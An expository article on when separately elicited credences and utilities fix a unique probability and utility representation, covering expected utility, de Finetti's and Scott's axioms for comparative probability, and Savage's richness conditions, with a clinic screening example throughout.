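# When separately elicited credences and utilities determine a unique probability and utility representation

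## What does it mean for a probability and a utility to be unique?

Decision theory describes a choice under uncertainty with two quantities, how probable the agent thinks each state of the world is and how much the agent values each possible outcome. Economists and psychologists can't observe either quantity directly, so they have to infer both, usually from the agent's preferences among options. If a different pair of probabilities and values explains the same preferences equally well, there is little reason to call the first pair the agent's beliefs and values. A line of theorems that begins with the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 gives conditions under which no other pair exists, apart from harmless changes of scale. These conditions are demanding, and they change when someone measures the probabilities and the values by different methods.

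### States, acts and expected utility

Suppose a screening assistant at a clinic must either treat a patient or wait. The patient is either ill or healthy. These are the two states of the world, which the assistant cannot influence and is uncertain about. An event is any set of states. The three outcomes are correct care (treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one alone), a needless treatment and a missed illness. An act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state.

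| Act | Patient ill | Patient healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | correct care | needless treatment |
| Wait | missed illness | correct care |

A credence is a degree of belief in an event, written as a number from 0 to 1. The assistant has credence 0.2 that the patient is ill, and so 0.8 that the patient is healthy. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Here it is easier to speak of losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed: correct care costs 0, a needless treatment costs 1 and a missed illness costs 8. The expected utility of an act *f* weights the utility of its outcome in each state *s* by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

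$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6. An assistant who maximises expected utility therefore treats, although the patient is probably healthy. With these losses, the two acts have equal expected loss when the credence that the patient is ill is 1/9, and treating is better at any higher credence.

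### Existence and uniqueness

Measurement reverses the calculation by working from choices back to numbers. A representation of a preference ranking is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent ranks *f* at least as high as *g* exactly when the expected utility of *f* is at least as great as that of *g*. A representation theorem shows that every ranking that meets certain conditions, called axioms, has a representation. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, separates this existence claim from the uniqueness result that usually accompanies it, which describes how any two representations of the same ranking must relate to each other.

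In the clinic example, a probability and utility representation exists but is far from unique. Suppose an observer knows only that the assistant prefers treating to waiting. The pair above fits this preference. So does a credence of 0.5 in illness with a loss of 2 for a missed illness, since treating then has an expected loss of 0.5 and waiting has one of 1. Even if the observer knew that the credence was 0.2, any loss above 4 for a missed illness would fit. Further preferences would rule out some of these pairs, and a uniqueness theorem needs enough preferences to rule out all but one.

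The axioms are therefore of two kinds. Some are necessary for a ranking to have a representation. Transitivity is one of these, because "at least as great as" is transitive among numbers. Others, which measurement theorists call structural axioms, are not necessary for a representation, but they guarantee that the agent has preferences over enough options. Elliott warns that an impressive uniqueness result may mostly reflect the strength of its structural axioms, or a restriction on the form of representation that the theorem allows.

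That restriction on form is important. Elliott discusses an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda that replaces every probability *P* with 9*P* + 1. The assistant's 0.2 and 0.8 become 2.8 and 8.2, which are not probabilities. But if the rule for combining the numbers also changes, so that each utility is weighted by the new number minus 1, treating scores −7.2 and waiting −14.4. These are nine times the old expected utilities, so every preference stays the same. Zynda took such cases to suggest that only the ordering of someone's credences is real. Elliott's answer seems better. He says the new numbers belong to a different system, much as a formula in physics looks different when the units change, and that the belief function, the utility function and the rule that joins them have to be interpreted together. On this answer, "unique" always means unique given the expected-utility rule.

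### Measuring utility with known chances

The measurement is easiest when the probabilities are not in question. Nothing in the formalism forces anyone to read them as credences. They can also be objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, and that is how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern read them in the 1940s. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are options that yield each prize with a stated chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the axioms in roughly this form:

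- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. (Many authors count these as two axioms.)
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is better than A, then exchanging A for B improves any lottery in which A has some chance, whatever the other prizes are. If B and A are equally good, the exchange makes no difference.

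Continuity lets us measure utilities, rather than only rank outcomes, by using a question that decision analysts call a standard gamble. The assistant compares a certain needless treatment with a gamble that yields correct care with probability *p* and a missed illness with probability 1 − *p*. It prefers the gamble at *p* = 0.99 and the needless treatment at *p* = 0.5. Suppose it is indifferent at *p* = 7/8. Independence implies that a greater chance of correct care always makes the gamble better, so there is no other point of indifference. If correct care has utility 1 and a missed illness has utility 0, the utility of a needless treatment must equal the expected utility of the gamble, 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 7/8.

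The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, and it was the only arbitrary step. Let *v* be any other utility function that fits the same answers. Indifference at 7/8 requires

$$v(\text{needless}) = \tfrac{7}{8}\,v(\text{correct}) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,v(\text{missed})$$

so once someone has picked *v* for the best and the worst outcome, the value in between follows. In general *v* = *au* + *b*, where *a* is the gap in *v* between the best outcome and the worst, and *b* is the value of the worst. A change of this kind, multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, is a positive affine transformation. The losses in the clinic are an instance, with *a* = 8 and *b* = −8: the utilities 1, 7/8 and 0 become 0, −1 and −8.

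Replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, never alters a choice, because probabilities sum to 1 and so every act's new expected utility is *a* times the old one plus *b*. On the scale from 0 to 1, treating scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.9 and waiting scores 0.8. On the scale of losses, they score −0.8 and −1.6, so treating is better on both scales. The ratio of the two losses depends on where the zero lies and disappears on the other scale, so it doesn't show that waiting is "twice as bad" as treating. Ratios of differences are the same on either scale, so they are real information about the assistant. Here, the step from correct care down to a missed illness is eight times the step down to a needless treatment.

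A transformation that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change the recommendation. Cubing the utilities 1, 7/8 and 0 lowers the utility of a needless treatment to about 0.67. Treating then has an expected utility of about 0.74, against 0.8 for waiting, so the recommendation changes from treating to waiting. Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the ranking alone, without the standard gamble, cannot distinguish them.

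The method does not fix a common zero or a common unit for different people. Two assistants who answer every question about lotteries identically may still differ in how much they care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers with the same preferences among holidays. For one, the destinations range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other, they range from bad to quite bad.

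Some preference rankings have no expected-utility representation, so the question of uniqueness does not arise for them. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, one of 100 tickets decides the prize. The first option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket. The second pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people prefer the first option. But when the 2,400 dollars that both options pay on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing, many people prefer the second. The first preference requires 0.34*u*(2400) to exceed 0.33*u*(2500) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second requires the reverse, so holding both violates independence.

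### Joint and separate elicitation

Outside a casino, problems rarely come with stated probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe two older approaches that each take one quantity as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probability as given and derived the utility. Ramsey and de Finetti, in their analysis of betting, took the value of money as given and derived the probability. In the clinic, the assistant would name a price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the patient is ill, and a colleague would then decide whether the assistant must buy or sell at that price. If the assistant names 10 dollars, they may have to sell a ticket they think is worth 20. If they name 30, they may have to overpay. The safe price is 20 dollars, which gives a credence of 0.2, provided that the assistant values money in proportion to its amount.

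Without that proviso, or something in its place, a choice between bets reflects both probability and utility and doesn't isolate either. The textbook chapter *Ramsey and Savage* describes a roommate who prefers a bet on a die to a bet on a Duke victory. The roommate may doubt that Duke will win, or may be nearly certain of it and badly need the extra five dollars that the die bet would pay. Ramsey compared the problem to separating two forces that act together.

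He also proposed a way to solve it, and this is joint elicitation: deriving both quantities from one preference ranking. As Elliott reconstructs the method, it starts with a search for an event to which the agent gives credence one half. The sign of such an event is that the agent, offered a good prize on one side of it and a poor prize on the other, does not care which side carries which. (The agent must also not care about the event for its own sake.) The event then serves as a fair coin. If the agent is indifferent between "A if it happens, D otherwise" and "B if it happens, C otherwise", the halves cancel and *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C). So the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, a derivation that MacBride and Marion (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out line by line. Equal gaps give a utility scale. The credence in any other event *E* then comes from what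 a gamble on it is worth to the agent, where X is the better prize and Y the worse:

$$P(E) = \frac{U(X \text{ if } E,\ Y \text{ otherwise}) - u(Y)}{u(X) - u(Y)}$$

Suppose the prizes have utilities 1 and 0, and the assistant values a gamble on the patient's illness the same as a sure prize of utility 0.2, so its credence in the illness is 0.2. On the scale of losses, where these three utilities become 0, −8 and −6.4, the credence is (−6.4 + 8)/(0 + 8), which is again 0.2. Changes to the unit and zero point of the utility scale cancel out of the fraction, so the theorem yields a single probability but a whole family of utilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved the same kind of uniqueness for a much wider class of acts.

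Joint elicitation requires the agent to rank acts that are unavailable or even impossible, as the table of acts shows. With two states and three outcomes, there are nine ways to assign outcomes to states, and Savage's theorem assumes that the agent ranks them all. Only two of the nine are open to the assistant. One of the others yields a missed illness in a healthy patient, which nobody could bring about. Joint elicitation also has trouble with an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes, whom the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek call the "Zen monk". The monk may think rain more likely than snow, but no bet will show it.

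Separate elicitation measures credences and utilities by different procedures, or from different sources. For example, one might ask the assistant how probable illness is, and obtain the losses from standard gambles with stated chances. The most practical reason to do this is that someone may want only one of the two. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers an outsider who wants an expert's opinion in order to make a decision of their own. A patient may trust the assistant's 0.2 and still assign needless treatment a loss of 5 rather than 1. For that patient, treating has an expected loss of 4 and waiting has an expected loss of 1.6, so the patient should wait, and a recommendation to treat would not have helped.

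Measuring credences and utilities separately also provides a check that a joint theorem cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the functions derived from Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but holds that the best explanation of the preferences is usually that they are. Elliott replies that the theorem was never meant to prove that the functions match the agent's attitudes, and that it assumes people act roughly according to expected utility and explains what the numbers mean on that assumption. On either position, an independent measurement of credence could agree with the derived one or contradict it.

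Separately elicited credences and utilities can conflict with what an agent does. Baccelli notes that inferring beliefs from preferences is meant, among other things, to ensure that they are the beliefs on which the agent is ready to act. Asking the agent for its credences does not ensure this. Suppose the assistant reports a credence of 0.2 and the standard gambles yield losses of 8 and 1, but the assistant waits. Given those losses, waiting makes sense only if the credence is at most 1/9. Given that credence, it makes sense only if the loss for a missed illness is at most 4. We cannot tell from this choice which measurement is wrong, or whether the assistant maximises expected utility at all. Even if each procedure gives a unique answer, the two answers together do not represent what the assistant does.

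When credences and utilities are elicited separately, a unique representation requires three things. The agent's judgements about events must fit only one probability, the utility must be unique up to unit and zero, and a further assumption must ensure that the two together account for the same agent's choices. If the agent obeys the axioms, stated chances determine the utility up to unit and zero. The probability has no such numerical scale to start from, only judgements that one event is at least as probable as another, for which de Finetti proposed separate axioms.

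## When does a ranking of finitely many events fix one probability function?

A comparative probability ranks events by "at least as probable as", without numbers. One could obtain it from the screening assistant by asking whether a cough is more likely to come from flu or from pneumonia, or by offering two tickets that pay the same prize, one on each event, and seeing which the assistant takes. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes a disagreement about what such a ranking is. For de Finetti and Savage, being more confident in *A* than in *B* roughly amounts to preferring a dollar bet on *A* to a dollar bet on *B*. Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce take it to be a judgement in its own right, which even the Zen monk could make. The results below hold on either view, because they depend only on the ranking.

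The notation *A* ≽ *B* means that *A* is at least as probable as *B*. If *B* ≽ *A* also holds, the two events tie, written *A* ~ *B*. If not, *A* is strictly more probable, written *A* ≻ *B* or *B* ≺ *A*.

### De Finetti's axioms

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, published axioms for such rankings in 1931. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, credit that paper with the first precise set of purely qualitative axioms for comparing events. He explained his aim in 1937, in a passage that Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, quotes: to start from qualitative axioms alone, arrive at a numerical measure of probability, and then derive the addition rule, on which the rest of the calculus of probability rests. The axioms are usually stated in this form:

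1. Order. The agent can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. Nontriviality. The sure event, which contains every state, is strictly more probable than the impossible event, which contains none.
3. Nonnegativity. No event is less probable than the impossible event.
4. Additivity. If *C* has no state in common with *A* or with *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ *C* ≽ *B* ∪ *C*.

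Additivity is the main constraint on the ranking. Suppose the patient's cough has exactly one of three causes: a cold, flu or pneumonia. If the assistant thinks flu more likely than pneumonia, it must also think "a cold or flu" more likely than "a cold or pneumonia". The cold adds the same probability to both sides, so it can't change which side is greater.

Konek gives an example of someone who breaks the axiom. A game-show contestant thinks the car is more likely to be behind door *a* than door *b*, and more likely to be behind *b* than *c*, but has no other opinions. Additivity requires them to think "*a* or *c*" more likely than "*b* or *c*", and they have no view on that. The contestant breaks the axiom only because they are undecided, which seems to be typical. Regoli remarks that most examples of behaviour that conflicts with these axioms seem to depend on requiring people to compare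 every pair of events.

Every probability function produces a ranking that satisfies all four axioms. De Finetti wanted to prove the converse, that every ranking that satisfies the axioms has an agreeing probability, meaning a probability function that orders all events exactly as the ranking does. He proved that an agreeing probability exists and is unique if, for every number *n*, the agent can divide the sure event into *n* equally probable events. No finite set of states meets this condition, but in 1951 he conjectured that for finite sets the four axioms alone guarantee an agreeing probability.

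### A ranking that no probability fits

The conjecture is true for up to four states, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes. It fails at five. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published a counterexample in 1959. Number the states from 1 to 5, and write 13 for the event that contains states 1 and 3. The ranking includes these four comparisons:

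4 ≺ 13, 23 ≺ 14, 15 ≺ 34, 134 ≺ 25

If a probability function agreed with the ranking, the probabilities of the five states would satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} p_4 &< p_1 + p_3 \\ p_2 + p_3 &< p_1 + p_4 \\ p_1 + p_5 &< p_3 + p_4 \\ p_1 + p_3 + p_4 &< p_2 + p_5 \end{aligned}$$

The left sides of the four lines sum to 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₃ + 2*p*₄ + *p*₅, and so do the right sides. Adding the lines would therefore make this sum less than itself, so no probability function agrees with the ranking.

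It remains to check that a ranking with these four comparisons can satisfy de Finetti's axioms. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, describes a general way to build such rankings by starting from a probability and breaking its ties. If the five states have weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, the two sides of each of the four comparisons weigh the same (7, 9, 12 and 14). Five more pairs of events tie, but only because each adds the same states to both sides of one of these four pairs. For example, 24 and 123 both weigh 11 because they are 4 and 13 with state 2 added.

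We next rank the two events in each of the four original pairs in the direction that the counterexample requires. Each of the five other pairs adds the same states to both events of an original pair, so we rank it in the same direction as that pair. This preserves additivity. Transitivity also holds because no three of the 32 events have the same weight, so each change only separates two events that were tied, which can't create a cycle.

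There is still something wrong with the ranking, and Slinko brings it out by translating comparisons into bets. Someone who thinks *B* more probable than *A* should be glad to accept a bet that pays 1 in the states that belong only to *B* and costs 1 in the states that belong only to *A*. Here are the four bets:

| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
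| 4 ≺ 13 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 23 ≺ 14 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 15 ≺ 34 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 134 ≺ 25 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent considers each bet strictly favourable, but the four together pay nothing in any state.

This defect is fairly mild, because nobody can use it to take the agent's money for certain. The original weights, divided by 28, never reverse the agent's strict comparisons, but they treat some strictly ranked pairs as ties. With five states, every strict ranking that satisfies the axioms has at least an approximate fit of this kind. With six states, some have no such fit, and an opponent can then combine bets that the agent accepts into one that loses in every state. Slinko reports that a computer search with Marston Conder found 5,202 such rankings.

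### Scott's cancellation condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also worked out what the axioms lacked, and the logician Dana Scott gave their condition a simpler form in 1964. Take two lists of events of the same length, *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ and *B*₁, …, *B*ₘ, in which every state occurs equally often. Write **1**_A for the function that equals 1 in the states that belong to *A* and 0 elsewhere. The condition is:

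$$\text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}_{A_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}_{B_i} \text{ and } A_i \succeq B_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } A_i \sim B_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The rule, closely paraphrased from *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014), is that if two lists pair events so that each event on one is no more probable than its partner on the other, and each state occurs equally often in both lists, then all the partners are equally probable. The counterexample breaks this rule with the lists 13, 14, 34, 25 and 4, 23, 15, 134. States 1, 3 and 4 occur twice in each list and states 2 and 5 once, yet all four comparisons are strict.

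Any ranking that comes from a probability function satisfies the condition. In every state, the same number of events on each list occur, so the probabilities on the two lists have the same total. If every event on one list is at least as probable as its partner, then none can be strictly more probable.

Two of de Finetti's requirements are short instances of Scott's. If *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, the lists *A*, *B*, *C* and *B*, *C*, *A* rule out *C* ≻ *A*, which gives transitivity. The lists *A*, *B* ∪ *C* and *B*, *A* ∪ *C* give additivity. The five-state ranking passes every test of length two or three and fails only at length four, so de Finetti's axioms do not rule it out.

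Proving that the condition is sufficient is harder, and Konek presents the argument in terms of bets. Each comparison *A* ≽ *B* becomes a bet that pays 1 if *A* occurs and costs 1 if *B* occurs. A bet is acceptable if it is a sum of such bets in non-negative amounts, and unacceptable if it is a weighted average of bets on the strictly less probable side of a comparison. Scott's condition guarantees that no bet is both. If one were, some combination of comparisons, at least one of them strict, would cancel in every state, as in the table above.

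The two sets of bets are convex and do not overlap, so by a standard theorem of geometry a plane separates them. The plane has one coefficient for each state. With these coefficients as weights, every acceptable bet has a value of at least zero and every unacceptable bet has a negative value. Nonnegativity ensures that no coefficient is negative, and nontriviality ensures that they are not all zero. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives the agreeing probability.

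The repair makes the axioms much more complicated, because Scott's condition is one axiom for each length of list, and no finite number of these lengths is enough for all cases. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) reports that for every *m* from 6 upwards, some ranking on *m* states satisfies the condition at length *m* − 2 but violates it at length *m* − 1. For any fixed number *n* of states, it is enough to check combinations of up to *n* + 1 different comparisons. Peter Fishburn conjectured that *n* − 1 would be enough, but Conder and Slinko refuted this in 2004 with a ranking on seven states.

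### Many probabilities for one ranking

Scott's condition guarantees that an agreeing probability exists, but not that there is only one. Suppose the assistant ranks the three causes of the cough, and every combination of them, without any ties. Here are two probability functions that order all eight events in the same way:

| Event | First probability | Second probability |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 | 0 |
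| pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| flu | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| cold | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| flu or pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| cold or pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| cold or flu | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| any of the three | 1 | 1 |

Infinitely many other probability functions fit the same ranking. The ranking requires only that pneumonia be less probable than flu, flu less probable than a cold, and a cold less probable than the other two together, which puts the probability of a cold below 1/2. Written in the order cold, flu, pneumonia, the probabilities that meet these requirements are the points inside the triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). Even after the assistant has answered every question about which of these events is more probable, its credence in pneumonia could be anything between 0 and 1/3.

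This range is too wide to settle the treatment decision. Suppose the treatment is for pneumonia, with the same losses as before, so that treating is better whenever the credence in pneumonia is above 1/9. Treating is then better under both columns of the table. But (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) also agrees with the ranking, and waiting is better under it because the credence in pneumonia is only 0.05.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes points out in *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability* that when the probability function is not unique, conditional probabilities and the independence of events aren't uniquely determined either. If a test rules out a cold, the probability of flu becomes 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, on the first function and 0.33/0.60 = 0.55 on the second. If one observer attributes the first function to the assistant and another attributes the second, they agree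 on every comparison it has made but expect it to have different credences after the test.

### How ties make the probability unique

To find the exact condition for uniqueness, we ask how much an agreeing probability *p* can change without altering the ranking. Let *q* be another probability and let *d* = *q* − *p* be the change in each state. Since *p* and *q* both sum to 1, the changes sum to 0. For the two columns above, *d* is −0.05 for a cold, −0.02 for flu and +0.07 for pneumonia.

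A strict comparison permits small changes of this kind. If *A* ≻ *B*, then *p*(*A*) exceeds *p*(*B*) by some margin, and because there are finitely many comparisons, there is a smallest margin. A small enough change in any direction therefore preserves every strict comparison. A tie restricts even small changes, because if *A* ~ *B*, then *q* must also give the two events equal probability, so the total change over the states in *A* must equal the total change over the states in *B*.

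If some nonzero *d* sums to 0 and satisfies the equation for every tie, then adding a small multiple of *d* to *p* gives a second agreeing probability. If only *d* = 0 meets these conditions, any agreeing *q* must equal *p*. So an agreeing probability is unique exactly when the equations for the ties, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, have a single solution. With *n* states, this requires *n* − 1 linearly independent ties, meaning that none of their equations follows from the others. Regoli takes this condition from Fishburn's *The Axioms of Subjective Probability* (1986).

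With three states, two suitable ties are enough. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for a cold, flu and pneumonia, and suppose the assistant judges that *a* ~ *b* ∪ *c* and *b* ~ *c*. Then

$$p_a = p_b + p_c, \qquad p_b = p_c, \qquad p_a + p_b + p_c = 1$$

The first and third equations give *p*ₐ = 1/2, and the second splits the remainder equally, so the probabilities are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is one of the corners of the triangle. With the first tie alone, the assistant's credence in a cold would be 1/2, but nothing would determine how the other half divides between flu and pneumonia.

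Counting the ties isn't enough, because some may follow from others. The weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 from the previous example produce four ties on five states, which is the right number. But the fourth equation follows from the other three, for the same reason that the four bets cancelled. This leaves room for other weights with the same ties, such as 3, 6, 7, 10 and 14, which also order all 32 events in the same way. Dividing each set by its sum gives different probabilities, with state 1 at 1/14 under the first and 3/40 under the second.

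The easiest way to satisfy the condition, as Suppes notes, is for all the states to be equally probable. Duncan Luce found a more general sufficient condition in 1967. He requires that, whenever *A* and *B* are disjoint events with *A* ≻ *C* and *B* ≽ *D*, some event as probable as *A* ∪ *B* contain two disjoint parts, one as probable as *C* and the other as probable as *D*. Regoli describes conditions of this type as requiring a rich supply of equally likely "copies" of events. On a finite set, Luce's condition and de Finetti's axioms together guarantee that exactly one probability function agrees with the ranking.

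Four states with probabilities 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 meet Luce's condition, because the three states of probability 1/5 provide the copies it requires. The assistant's (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) doesn't meet it, although it is the only probability function that fits its ranking. Let *A* be a cold, and let *B*, *C* and *D* all be flu. Luce's condition then requires an event of probability 3/4 with two separate parts of probability 1/4 each. The only events of probability 3/4 are "a cold or flu" and "a cold or pneumonia", and each contains only one such part.

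In *Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989), Fishburn and Fred Roberts gave three systems of axioms that extend Luce's condition to some of the cases it leaves out. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) considers how many probability functions are each the only one to agree with some ranking. There are few when the number of states is small. With three states, all of them possible, the only such functions are equal thirds and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), apart from relabelling. The number grows rapidly as states are added, and the abstract describes an "amazing number and variety" of such functions for even modest numbers of states. As Slinko notes, a ranking with a unique agreeing probability cannot be strict, so every one of these functions depends on ties.

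Suppes doubted that finite rankings were worth studying at length, and suspected that even a general qualitative condition for uniqueness would be uninteresting. He may be right about the foundations of probability. But the condition is useful for eliciting credences, where one can ask only finitely many questions, because it shows which further ties would leave only one probability function.

### Eliciting a set of probabilities

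So an elicitation that records only finitely many strict comparisons yields a set of probabilities rather than a single one, if there are at least two states and the answers are consistent with some probability. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of probabilities a credal set, and *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) treats rankings as special credal sets. Further answers can shrink the set, but a strict answer never reduces it to a single probability.

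In the game-show example, the interviewer can soon run out of questions. If the contestant judges *a* more probable than *b*, and *b* more probable than *c*, the remaining possible probability functions form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Additivity then settles every other comparison except *a* against "*b* or *c*". If the contestant says that *a* is less probable, the triangle shrinks to the one in the cough example, and there are no more comparisons to ask about among these eight events. To narrow the probabilities further, the interviewer needs new events to compare with these, such as the outcomes of a randomising device.

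Ties would help, but they are harder to elicit than strict comparisons. One method is to ask whether the agent minds exchanging the prizes on two disjoint events, which is how Ramsey looked for an event with credence one half. *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability* (Chew, Sagi and Wang 2021) builds a unique probability on finite sets from indifference to such exchanges, without requiring a rich set of outcomes or restricting the agent's attitude to risk.

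An agent who reports a tie may mean only that it can't tell the two events apart. If the assistant's two ties hold only to within 0.02, its credence in a cold lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and its credences in flu and pneumonia each lie between 0.235 and 0.265. The ties then no longer fix a unique probability function, but they come close. Recording "no opinion" as a tie is a more serious mistake, because it adds an equation that the agent never endorsed. Konek's example is someone with no view on whether copper is more likely to pass one price than nickel is to pass another. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) treats strict and non-strict comparisons as separate data, since neither kind can be derived from the other when the ranking is incomplete.

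A decision may not require a unique probability. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so an act that does better at every corner of the set does better throughout it. For the strict ranking of the three causes, treating does better at the two corners where pneumonia has probability 1/3 or 1/4, but waiting does better at the corner where it has probability 0, so the ranking doesn't settle whether to treat. If the assistant now judges flu and pneumonia equally probable, and its other comparisons stay strict, its credence in pneumonia must lie between 1/4 and 1/3. This tie doesn't make the probability unique, but every remaining probability of pneumonia is above 1/9, so the assistant should treat.

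## What do richness and continuity conditions add?

De Finetti's axioms allowed the assistant's credence in pneumonia to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, even after an interviewer had asked every available question about the three causes of the cough. The interviewer can ask more questions by introducing a wheel with ten sectors. Suppose the assistant considers the sectors equally probable, and considers pneumonia at least as probable as the pointer stopping in one of two given sectors but less probable than it stopping in one of three. Any probability function that agrees with these judgements gives each sector 1/10, so it gives pneumonia at least 0.2 and less than 0.3. With 100 sectors, the range might narrow to at least 0.23 and less than 0.24, and with 1,000, to at least 0.237 and less than 0.238.

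In general, suppose the agent can divide the sure event into *N* equally probable cells. Let *k*(*A*, *N*) be the largest number of cells that are together no more probable than *A*. Then

$$\frac{k(A,N)}{N} \le P(A) \le \frac{k(A,N)+1}{N}$$

so two agreeing probabilities can differ on *A* by at most 1/*N*. If the agent can make such a division for every *N*, they can't differ at all. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) uses the same counts to define the probability:

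$$P(A) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{k(A,N)}{N}$$

The paper compares this to finding the area of a figure by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting squares. Numbers defined this way obey the addition rule. If *A* and *B* are disjoint and their counts are *k* and *m*, then *A* ∪ *B* is at least as probable as *k* + *m* cells and less probable than *k* + *m* + 2 cells. The possible two-cell discrepancy becomes negligible as *N* grows.

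An interviewer can find the count on a wheel with 1,000 sectors in at most ten comparisons by halving the remaining range each time.

### From equal cells to Savage's postulate

De Finetti in 1931 and Koopman in 1940 both assumed that the agent can find any number of equally probable cells. Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, says that Koopman's treatment was more detailed but needed more complex axioms about conditional comparisons. Savage thought that critics might fairly call the assumption "flagrantly ad hoc" (quoted in Liu 2020, *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*). Savage added that it would be more acceptable if the agent were convinced that a single coin somewhere in the world was fair, though he considered such a coin an idealisation.

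Savage therefore looked for a condition that does not mention equal cells. He stated his sixth postulate for acts, but it implies this condition on events:

*If E ≻ F, then the agent can divide the sure event into finitely many cells P₁, …, Pₙ such that E ≻ F ∪ Pᵢ for every cell.*

Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.33 in flu and 0.27 in pneumonia, and the cells are the 32 possible results of five tosses of a fair coin. Each result has a probability of about 0.031, so "pneumonia or this particular result" has a probability of at most about 0.301, and flu is still more probable. A biased coin can also work. If it lands heads 70 percent of the time, eight tosses are enough, because even the most probable result, eight heads, has a probability below 0.06.

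Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, split this condition into two parts:

- **Fineness.** For every event *E* with some probability, the agent can divide the sure event into finitely many cells that are each less probable than *E*.
- **Tightness.** If *E* ≻ *F*, there is an event *C* such that *E* ≻ *F* ∪ *C* ≻ *F*.

Fineness requires infinitely many states. In a finite space, some event has the lowest nonzero probability. Every partition of the sure event has at least one cell with nonzero probability, and that cell must be at least as probable as this event.

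Savage's proof that the probability is unique uses cells that are only nearly equal. In an almost uniform partition, any *r* + 1 cells are at least as probable as any *r* cells. Call a probability *P* almost agreeing if *A* ≽ *B* always implies *P*(*A*) ≥ *P*(*B*), which still allows *P* to give two strictly ranked events the same number. If there are *n* cells, the probabilities of the most probable *r* total at least *r*/*n*, and those of the least probable *r* + 1 total at most (*r* + 1)/*n*. The first total cannot exceed the second, so any *r* cells have a probability of at most (*r* + 1)/*n*. By the same reasoning, they have at least (*r* − 1)/*n*. An event ranked between *k* cells and *k* + 1 cells therefore has a probability in an interval of width 3/*n*. This interval is wider than with equal cells, but it also shrinks to a single number as *n* grows.

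To construct these partitions, Savage divides an event into two parts and a remainder, such that either part together with the remainder is at least as probable as the other part. He then repeatedly moves some of the remainder into the two parts, each time leaving a remainder at most half as probable as the last. Fineness guarantees that the remainder eventually becomes less probable than any given event *F* that has some probability, because it allows the sure event to be divided into finitely many cells, each less probable than *F*. If no remainder ever became less probable than *F*, a late remainder would be at least as probable as one cell, the one before it as two cells, the one before that as four, and so on. An early remainder would then be at least as probable as the sure event, which is impossible. In the limit, this procedure splits the event into two nearly equal halves, and further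 halving produces almost uniform partitions with as many cells as the proof needs.

This establishes that exactly one probability *P* almost agrees with the ranking. Tightness is needed to show that *P* also agrees with every strict comparison. If *E* ≻ *F*, tightness implies that there is an event *C* such that *F* ∪ *C* ranks strictly between them. The part of *C* outside *F* then ranks above the empty event, and fineness ensures that its numerical probability is positive. So *P*(*E*) ≥ *P*(*F* ∪ *C*) > *P*(*F*).

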